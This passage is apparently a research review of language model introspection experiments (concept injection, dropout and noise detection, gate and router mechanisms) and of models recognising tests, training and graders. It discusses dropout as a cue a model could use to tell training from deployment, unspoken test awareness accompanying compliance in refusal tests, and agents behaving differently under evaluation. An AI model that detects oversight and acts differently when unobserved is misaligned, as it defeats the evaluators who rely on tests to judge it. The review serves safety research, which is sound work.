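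*Introspection or confusion?*, an online post, reports this pattern in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. Stronger injections moved the model's scores towards "yes" both when it was asked about an injected thought and when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. The post suggests that a large disturbance pulls any strong preference back towards zero. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) credits the same objection to Hahami and colleagues, who raised it in December 2025. Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that a general shift towards "yes" accounted for all of the apparent detection.

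Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their activations. The experiment paired real changes with sham runs in which nothing changed. The models' reports distinguished the two with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained to report such changes scored almost 1, so the test could register success. One model without this training, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial but expressed less confidence in it after a real change. Its confidence distinguished real changes from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

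Much larger models did better. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50.

While injecting a thought into Qwen, the researchers also asked it whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers it said "yes" to this about as often as it did about itself, so the results at those layers could be due entirely to a bias toward saying "yes". At others, such as layer 30, it said "yes" about itself more often. Even there the bias was considerable. At one injection strength, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. These results suggest that Qwen can detect injections,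 but that its raw "yes" rates overstate this ability.

The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Neither named it correctly in more than 14% of answers at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's specific wrong guesses were "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this is more than sensitivity to anything irregular. The answer depends on the mechanism behind the reports.

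### Asking which sentence changed

To fix this, Hahami and colleagues asked the model where the injection was instead of whether there was one. The model read ten short, neutral sentences while the experimenter added a concept vector to the activations of one of them. The experimenter also wrote the start of the answer, which said that there had been an injection, so the model only had to supply a sentence number. A bias towards "yes" can't help with this task. A preference for one number can't help either, because each sentence was the target equally often, so always giving the same answer would score 10%.

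The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, depended heavily on where the vector went in:

| Layer of injection | Strength | Correct sentence named |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
| 11 to 20 | All tested | About 10% or less |

The same model whose "yes" answers carried no information could therefore locate a change, provided it came early in the network. After a late change, few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer. *Introspection via localization* (2025), a post from the same month, also uses localisation because introspection is hard to separate from noise in small models.

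Rubin and colleagues ran a nine-sentence version on the base model of OLMo 3 32B. The model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected a vector at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they injected one six layers later. Chance was 11%. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't localise changes. The high score isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to small changes either, because the injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer.

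### Dropout and noise

There is another possible explanation for good localisation. The altered sentence might attract the model's answer whatever the question. Fornasiere and colleagues tested for this in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, using changes that have no meaning of their own. Take one number $h_i$ in the output of one of the network's components. The two changes are

$$\text{dropout: } h_i \to \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,h_i \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } h_i \to h_i + \varepsilon_i$$

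Here $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random draw from $N(0, \sigma^2)$. Dropout sets some activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Dropout and Gaussian noise both leave the average value of $h_i$ unchanged, so unlike a concept vector, they do not push the model towards any topic.

In the localisation test, each of eight models read two copies of the same sentence, labelled A and B. The researchers perturbed one copy at every layer and asked which copy they had changed. Without a perturbation, the models performed at chance, except for one that answered "neither". Once the perturbation was strong enough, all eight reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. Most still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long. The results held whether or not the researchers announced the perturbation beforehand, and perturbing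 only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all of them.

To check whether models would choose the perturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers gave them two sentences on different subjects, perturbed one, and asked a simple question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the perturbed sentence would be right half the time. Very strong perturbations damaged comprehension, but every model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the change and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, this range was a dropout rate of about 18% to 54%.

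A second control tested whether models could find the perturbed sentence only because the perturbation made it improbable to them, the signal that G. and Lindsey measured on inserted text. This explanation fails for most models, because perturbing the second copy of the sentence made it more probable.

The researchers then showed the models one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. No model answered "yes" for more than 12.6% of the unperturbed sentences. At the top of the usable range, most answered "yes" for at least 66% of the sentences perturbed with dropout and 95.9% of those perturbed with noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse.

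The yes-bias objection applies here too, so Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed sentences and then asked about other things. "Yes" answers stayed rare when the question was whether an English sentence was in French. As with Lindsey's control, this doesn't rule out a yes-bias, because a model that is confident in "no" can shift a lot towards "yes" without changing its answer. Questions with no correct answer, such as whether a coin tossed earlier had landed on heads, were more useful. The researchers concluded that the perturbations alone could not explain the rise in "yes" answers about perturbation.

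Olmo 3.1 32B is a good example of why detection and localisation need separate tests. It rarely reported a perturbation but was very good at locating one. Its developers have published versions from each stage of training, which helps to explain the difference:

| Stage | Locating the perturbation | Answering whether there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Most of pretraining | Near chance | Not tested |
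| Finished base model | Above chance, and nearly perfect if only the scores for A and B count | At chance |
| After training on example answers | Above 95% | Says "yes" more often as strength rises |
| After training on preferences between answers | Above 95% | Says "yes" less often at every strength |

Training on preferences also made the model answer "no" more often to questions like the one about the coin. The model had become more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, but it was no less sensitive to the perturbation. An evaluator who used only the yes-or-no question would have wrongly concluded that the model could not detect the perturbation.

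The ability to localise a change therefore emerges late in pretraining, as Rubin and colleagues also found. The ability to report injected concepts seems to emerge later. Lindsey's base models gave many false alarms and had no net success once these were counted, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to post-training. One plausible reason is that choosing between two sentences requires only comparing them, whereas a yes-or-no answer also requires an estimate of how much disturbance is normal.

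### Dropout as a possible sign of training

Developers switch dropout off at deployment, so a model that recognised dropout could tell training from deployment even if its training conversations looked just like real ones. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a model could have an incentive to give the expected answer in training and a different one elsewhere. Good behaviour in training would then be weaker evidence of how the model would behave in deployment.

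For this to happen, a model would have to distinguish dropout from other disturbances. The researchers tested this by perturbing a sentence and asking the model whether they had used dropout or noise. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, answered correctly more often as either perturbation grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards the word "dropout", which it chose 95.8% of the time under the weakest dropout and 99.0% under the strongest. It correctly answered "noise" only 4.4% of the time under the weakest noise and 14.5% under the strongest. When the labels were instead "masking" and "jitter", which it favoured about equally, it identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

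Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that they already associated the words with the right perturbations. This is surprising because, according to the developers' technical reports, none of the eight models had been trained with either perturbation.

These results fall well short of showing that a model can recognise its own training. Many recent language models are trained without dropout, although some, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, still use it. The tests also used stronger perturbations than training might. At a dropout rate of 10%, a common setting, six of the eight models could not tell which sentence the researchers had perturbed. Dropout in training also affects every token, so the model would have no undisturbed sentence for comparison.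 A model trained with dropout might become more sensitive to it or might treat it as normal, a question Fornasiere and colleagues leave to future work.

### Injections in an earlier turn

Lindsey's main experiment kept injecting the vector while the model answered, which can push the model into saying the injected word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen named the right concept far less often.

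In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the middle third of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's layers only while the model processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. By then, the only trace of the injection was in the internal states the model had stored for the earlier tokens.

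With a plain description of the set-up, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Even without the document, the network's later layers carried a strong signal in favour of "yes", but the last few layers weakened it, so a test that looked only at the model's answers would have missed it.

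The increase was not confined to questions about injection:

| Question put to the model | Largest rise in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Whether it detects an injected thought | 39.1 points |
| Facts that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids | 25.8 points |
| Matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza | 8.0 points |
| Plain facts | Under 0.2 points |

With some of the documents the researchers tried, the model's answers about commonly mistaken facts shifted more than its answer about injection did. The yes-bias objection would predict this, since the model is less certain about those facts.

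Better evidence comes from asking the model which concept the researchers had injected. The model answered by choosing a number from a shuffled list of nine concepts, so a greater tendency to output the injected word could not help it choose correctly. With the best of 24 prompt variants, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the true concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Information about the concept had clearly persisted from the earlier turn, but this does not show that the model recognised it as the result of an intervention.

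Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, balanced accuracy was between 68% and 84%, even when meaningless filler replaced the explanatory document. A model could answer that question by detecting the lingering concept, without detecting that someone had put it there. The model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they correctly described the injection. It seems to have had little information about the kind of intervention.

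Other models responded differently to the explanatory document. With it, Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Every prompt indicated in advance which messages might be affected, so these experiments measure detection, not whether a model can work out when the change occurred.

An injection in an earlier turn can also keep a model from recognizing another intervention. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread before the forced word, the model didn't notice the injection and was more likely to say it had intended the answer, sometimes inventing a reason. Injecting the concept after the forced word did not have this effect.

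## How the report of a change is produced inside the network

For a model to identify an altered sentence, some part of the network has to carry information about the change from that sentence to the token where the answer begins, and that information has to affect the answer. In a transformer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and components called MLPs process each token separately. Researchers use a method called patching to find out which of these components matter. They run the text with and without the change, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

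### Silencing a default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, produces a yes-or-no report of a change. The researchers injected a concept at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It said yes in about 39% of trials and gave no false alarms. The MLP in layer 45 affected detection most. When the researchers replaced its output with the average from runs without an injection, detection fell to 24%.

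To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, separately trained approximations that split an MLP's work into many small features. The features they found work in two stages:

1. Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes harder in that feature's preferred direction. Some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others respond to interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential.
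2. Gate features, in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "no". They are typically most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers suppress them.

An injection therefore makes the model answer "yes" largely by suppressing the gate features that otherwise make it answer "no". When the researchers reset the main gate features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into an ordinary run made the model report a nonexistent injection up to 25.1% of the time.

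Resetting the 200 features that most promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference to detection. This is evidence against the simplest form of the yes-bias objection, in which an injection just pushes the model towards "yes". But many of the gate features are active around negative answers in general, so the results are still compatible with a version of the objection in which a large disturbance weakens any confident "no".

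### What preference training adds

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and the main gate feature responded much more weakly to injections than it did afterwards. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms stayed common after training on example answers and almost disappeared after training on preferences, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

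The researchers then retrained the earlier OLMo checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Preference pairs | +14.4 points |
| Only the preferred answers, as examples | −13.5 points |
| Pairs with the preference assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| Pairs with every preference reversed | −21.8 points |

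The ability to report a change depended on the comparison between a better and a worse answer. The pairs of answers came from a general-purpose collection covering areas such as code, mathematics and science, and removing any one area did not eliminate the ability. It seems to be a by-product of ordinary training, although the researchers could not explain how it arises.

Post-training also seems to make models under-report injections. The researchers removed from Gemma's activations a direction associated with refusing requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

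### Gate heads and router heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examined how a model reports where a change occurred, using ten labelled words and a "none" option. The labels in this ten-position task were digits, letters or number words, either in order or shuffled. These are the averages over all six versions:

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
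|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Gemma scored 84% when the labels were digits in order but 39% when they were shuffled number words. Guessing among the ten positions would score 10%.

Two groups of attention heads produce these answers. One group, the gate heads, consists of 32 heads in the middle layers and affects whether the model reports any position. When the researchers restored the normal outputs of Gemma's gate heads during an injection, "none" answers rose from 24% to 81%. When they copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, position reports rose from 12% to 63%.

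The router heads, one or two heads in a later layer, help select the position. After an injection, they attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers redirected this attention to another word, that word's label became the most common answer in all three models, averaged over the six versions.

A crossed patching experiment separated the two roles. Starting from a run without an injection, the researchers gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. The answers mostly followed the router heads:

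| Model | Router heads' position | Gate heads' position | Each other position | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 3% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 5% | 2% | 39% |

The gate heads can also block a report when the router heads carry the location of the change. With normal gate outputs and injected router outputs, Qwen answered "none" 76% of the time, compared with 38% in an ordinary injected run. A model can therefore carry information about where a change occurred and still answer that there was none. The two groups' roles overlap, since both have some effect on how often the model reports a position.

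The two studies use the word "gate" for different components. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered much and traced detection mainly to MLPs. The tasks may explain the difference. In the yes-or-no test, the injection was still present where the model began its answer, so attention did not have to bring it from elsewhere. In the ten-position task, the only altered word came earlier in the prompt.

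The position of these heads may also explain why Llama 3.1 8B could not locate late injections in Hahami and colleagues' test. Its gate heads are in layers 13 to 16 and its router head is in layer 17, so they may have little chance to pass on a late change. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Hahami and colleagues also suggest that the signal fades before it can affect the output.

### What a probe can read before the model can answer

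During pretraining, the location of a change can be decoded from the network's activations long before the model can report it. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe on OLMo 3 32B's activations at the end of the prompt to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. They compared the probe with the model's own answers at different stages of pretraining, using strong injections at the first layer. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

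The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none in its prompt. Still, pretraining between these two stages raised the probe's score by less than one point and the model's by 78, so the model mainly developed the ability to turn the information into an answer.

Some of the information is in the network before training. On the untrained OLMo network, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Rubin and colleagues also tested three networks with random weights, giving them only the sentences, without instructions or a question. With an injection eight times the size of a typical activation, probes identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without an injection, they scored about 11%.

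Attention carried this trace, which disappeared when the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the altered sentence. Even random attention weights spread a disturbance differently depending on where it began, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about interventions.

The traces were also fragile. The accuracy of a probe trained on numbered sentences fell to about chance when the researchers removed the numbers, although this also shortened the text. In the same test on the pretrained network, the probe scored about 14% even when there was no injection to find. This score is unexplained, so the results do not show how pretraining changes the spread of the trace.

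Ferrara found a similar gap for detection. In two models whose yes-or-no reports were no better than chance, linear probes distinguished real interventions from sham ones with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. The gating results show one way this could happen, though those experiments used different models.

### Can models locate random directions?

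Random vectors have no meaning, so injecting them can help show whether these mechanisms respond to any disturbance or only to concepts. The results seem to conflict. In one setting, Rubin and colleagues' model located 32.6% of random injections and 42.8% of concept injections, where chance was 11.1%. In the ten-position task with random directions, Qwen scored 0.8%, Llama 6.7% and Gemma 0%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* concludes that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not merely to the presence of an injection.

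The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Nine-sentence test | Ten-position test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base model | Models with post-training |
| Injection layer (counting from 0) | 6 | 0 or 3 |
| Size relative to a typical activation | 4 times | 3, 5 or 6 times |
| Altered text | Every word of a sentence | One word |
| Possible answers | Nine sentences | Ten positions or "none" |
| Concepts | 19, not selected for success | 100 from the 300 that models located best |

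Differences in layer and strength probably do not explain the conflict, because both studies used strong injections in early layers. However, vectors of the same relative size may disturb one network more than another. The ten-position study also chose its layers and strengths to suit concept vectors, which put random directions at a disadvantage.

The "none" option probably matters more. After random injections, Qwen named a position in only 3.4% of trials, about as often as with no injection. Its score could not have exceeded 3.4% even if its router heads had located every injection perfectly. When Qwen or Llama did name a position, it was correct about a quarter of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is weak evidence that some location information reached their answers. Without an injection, Qwen named a position on only one of the 30 prompts, so a few unusual prompts may account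 for most of these answers. Gemma never named the correct position.

The selection of concepts exaggerated the contrast further. The researchers chose the words that the models located best but did not screen the random directions. A sample of words that did badly in the final round of screening scored 21% in Llama, 18% in Gemma and 1.7% in Qwen, where they did hardly better than random directions.

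The successful words differed from the poor ones mainly in how sensitive the gate heads were to them. They changed the heads' inputs only 8–22% more than the poor words did, but the heads were 20–80% more sensitive to those changes. A random direction may similarly leave a trace that a probe can locate but that the gate heads barely respond to. Repeating the ten-position test without the "none" option would show whether this is right.

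### Anomaly detection or introspection?

Researchers also disagree about what a correct report means. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model registers that something is unusual and separately works out what it might be. In one experiment, they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread". This hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and detection by up to 11.4. Stopping the injection before the answer hardly affected detection but made correct naming much rarer. Correct names also appeared later in the answers than wrong ones.

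The circuit in Gemma 3 27B supports this separation between detecting an injected thought and naming it. Resetting the circuit's gate features cut detection by about three-quarters. But when the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that there was an injected thought, the same reset reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also varied by concept, with Gemma detecting "garlic" in every trial and "silk" in none.

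*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that in the usual test, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations, so a correct answer could be a response to either the unusual state or the alteration. The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections. When they offered a third answer for altered text, the models still could not reliably distinguish altered text from altered activations.

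The paper also argues that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own state as altered, not merely react to the alteration. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever they exceeded a certain size could detect interventions without such a representation.

In reply, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection. It also cites the poor results for random directions as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. Differences in test design limit that evidence, and a learned detector could be sensitive to some directions and not others, as individual evidence carriers are. In a further control, the researchers replaced one of the ten words with another and left the activations unchanged. The models named the replacement's position at most 11% of the time, so they were not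 simply picking out a word that looked out of place. However, the prompt had asked about changes to the model's internal state.

According to the study, location information alone is also not enough to produce a report, which suggests that the network processes the information before answering. This is only indirect evidence of self-representation, since a simple two-stage alarm could behave the same way.

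A model can point to the altered sentence without identifying the injected concept or representing its own state, so those questions matter only for claims about introspection. But it also matters for localisation whether the model is merely reacting to anything unusual. These tests disturb one passage in otherwise ordinary text, so the most unusual passage is usually the altered one. A real conversation may contain strange passages that nobody has altered, and a model that reacts to anything unusual could mistake one of them for an intervention.

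## Whether models recognise tests and training episodes

In a staged test, operators write most of the episode, so there may be no ordinary text for an altered passage to stand out from. The model must then infer whether the whole episode came from deployment, testing or training. Each episode is a single unlabelled sample from a mixture of the three.

### Asking models which transcripts are tests

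*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts of chats and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The deployment transcripts came from public sources, such as coding sessions that developers had published. Each model read a transcript and answered questions about it, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark or a production setting. A transcript's score, P(eval), is the share of questions that the model answered with "evaluation".

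The best wording differed between models, so the researchers chose the questions separately for each one. They tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the one that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. With so many combinations, the best result could be partly due to luck, but in a check on four models, the chosen questions also worked well on transcripts that had not been used to choose them.

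The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Developer | Earliest model tested | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The trend within each company suggests that recognition improves with capability, and all three companies have released stronger models since. The Anthropic row exaggerates the effect of time, because its earliest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also its smallest.

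Li and colleagues chose AUROC because a question that mentions evaluation might make a model answer "evaluation" more often for every transcript. AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so a uniform shift doesn't affect it. But it is a poor guide to how often a model would be right in practice. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the scores for tests and non-tests are normally distributed with the same spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 and a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 54% of the tests. If 1% of its episodes were tests, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

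The answers also depended on which aspect of a test the question mentioned. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks. It almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind them (0.00 to 0.05), but scored them above 0.89 when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a realistic task can have a practical purpose and still belong to a benchmark, so "Is this a test?" does not always have a single correct answer, even for someone with all the facts.

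Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The models also judged finished transcripts, whereas an agent partway through a task has seen only the beginning.

### Who wrote the transcript

A model might separate the two groups by recognising something other than a test. Li and colleagues checked one possibility, the identity of the model that had written the assistant's side. Six models each judged real coding sessions from all six, with about 50 sessions for every pairing. None of these sessions was a test, so an ideal judge would have scored them all at 0:

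| Author of the session | Average P(eval) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT models | 0.53 |
| Gemini models | 0.60 |

Every judge rated the sessions by Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Which model wrote a session accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and further analysis traced this mainly to the model's style rather than to the tasks. A benchmark whose deployment transcripts come mostly from one company's models can therefore favour some judges over others for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

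False alarms can also be common. On average, the judges said "evaluation" in about half of their answers about real sessions, although this experiment used two fixed questions instead of the ones chosen for each judge.

Replacing up to nine of a transcript's last messages with new ones written by the judging model did not solve the problem, because the original author still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance. The researchers recommend comparing a model's tests with deployment transcripts from the same model family. Where none exist, they adjust the deployment scores for differences between authors. This adjustment brought the results closer to those from same-family transcripts.

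*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to make tests more realistic. It starts from real, anonymised conversations and keeps their beginnings fixed, so the tested model receives requests that users really made. As in the running example's matched replacement, the requests have the same distribution in testing and deployment. But if the fixed part includes an older model's replies, the tested model could still use their style to tell the test from deployment.

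### Recognition that the output doesn't mention

To test whether a model recognises a test when nobody asks, which direct questions don't show, Heidari and colleagues examined the activations of their six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's activations between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

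The probe had to separate real user chats from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. At other layers it was much worse, and in the Olmo models it sometimes fell below chance. A random direction did not do as well, so it isn't the case that almost any direction would separate the prompts. But benchmark questions also differ from user chats in topic and style, and the probe's direction may partly track those differences rather than whether a prompt is a test.

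The models' outputs rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Most of the others scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous sign. No model made explicit statements about a test or adapted strategically in more than 0.2% of responses. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower score when in doubt, so the measured rates of awareness are conservative.

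The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted what the model would write. In four of the six models, a random direction could correlate with the ratings more strongly than the probe did. But pushing the activations toward the "evaluator" side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. So the direction can affect what a model writes about being tested, even if it normally has little influence.

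The Olmo checkpoints show when this developed. The probe already worked on the base models. Training on example answers then made the probe more accurate, and the share of responses with any sign of awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller Olmo model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. Later training for reasoning raised the larger model's share to 6.1%.

Larger commercial models have mentioned tests much more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over training. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

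### Reasoning about a grader during training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader scores each episode, so a model could also infer that it is being graded. Anthropic monitored grader awareness throughout the RL of Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcripts and flagged those in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader or a reward. It did not count episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, since reasoning about a grader would be expected there.

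At the start of RL, Anthropic found reasoning about graders in most of the long agentic coding episodes. Episode length changed during training, and longer episodes had different rates from shorter ones, so Anthropic compared similar episodes. Within each category, the rate stayed fairly constant, so the habit must have come from earlier training. Claude Opus 5 reasoned about graders at a similar rate on tasks from 16 coding environments that Anthropic had selected for high rates.

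In environments that train alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the rate was only about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness of a grader more worrying in these environments because it could undermine oversight. The company believes most of the flagged episodes involved no attempt to exploit the grader.

These figures do not establish that Mythos 5.1 can recognise training. All the measured episodes had a grader, so they could not include false alarms. A model that assumed a hidden grader in every coding task, including tasks from paying users, would produce the same figures. A fair test would compare how often the model assumes a grader in training with how often it does so on similar tasks in deployment.

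A model that reasons about a grader may also think it is in either training or testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, notes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. The two can look alike from inside an episode, apart from possible signs such as dropout. Still, some models reason about training specifically. In the post *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) argues for filtering such information out of training data and reports that Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how a particular RL algorithm reinforces behaviour.

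### Measuring unspoken awareness in Claude models

Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model does not put into words. For Mythos 5.1, it used a natural language autoencoder, which generates an English description of the activations at one token. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written.

In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. Mythos 5.1 declined to make major decisions for the user and recommended friends and a therapist. The conversation never mentioned grading, yet the descriptions included "a reward-model scoring example" and a synthetic conversation "being evaluated". The model did not consider whether the scenario was a role play or a test in its visible reasoning until much later, and then only briefly.

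Other transcripts contained the same kind of unspoken awareness alongside bad behaviour. In some, the activations represented the situation as a fake environment for testing whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. Awareness can therefore accompany good or bad behaviour, but we can't tell how often from these examples, because Anthropic drew them mostly from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. They also come from an early version of the model. A trained system produced the descriptions of the activations, and it may have expressed their content imperfectly.

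The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, gives a frequency. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, in which one model puts another through simulated scenarios. A judge then rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A rating of 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak, or that the awareness had no connection to anything the model did. A rating of 6 or more meant that the judge had connected the awareness to a particular choice or action. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema compares the share of transcripts that reached 6:

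| Model | Share rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The 43% could be cases where Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it recognised a test, cases where it behaved worse because it thought nothing was at stake, or a mixture. Someone deciding how far to trust the audit would need to know which, and whether the affected choices were serious or trivial.

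Mythos 5.2 may have recognised more than 43% of the tests, because ratings below 6 include awareness that had no visible effect. Its choices may have depended on that awareness in fewer than 43% of them, because the judge inferred the connection from a single run of each scenario. Confirming the connection would require rerunning each scenario with the awareness suppressed and comparing the choices. This is feasible in principle, since Li and colleagues cite several studies that changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering representations of such awareness.

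As with grader awareness, even if a model often takes tests to be tests, that does not show it can distinguish them from deployment. Researchers would also have to run the same pipeline on real conversations to measure how often models mistake those for tests.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long agent tasks in which the agent must decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable situations from real use at OpenAI. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Evaluators often worry about the opposite gap, in which models behave better when they recognise a test.

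Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's objective had a large effect, raising success if the stated objective was correct and lowering it if it was wrong.

This fits the earlier point that a regime label is useless when the best action is the same in both regimes. The objective is more useful because it indicates which action the grader will reward.

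The first result has another possible explanation. If the agents had already recognised most of the evaluations, being told would have added little information, and the lack of change would not show that recognition has no effect. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making the same statement in real tasks, where the agents would be less likely to suspect a test already.

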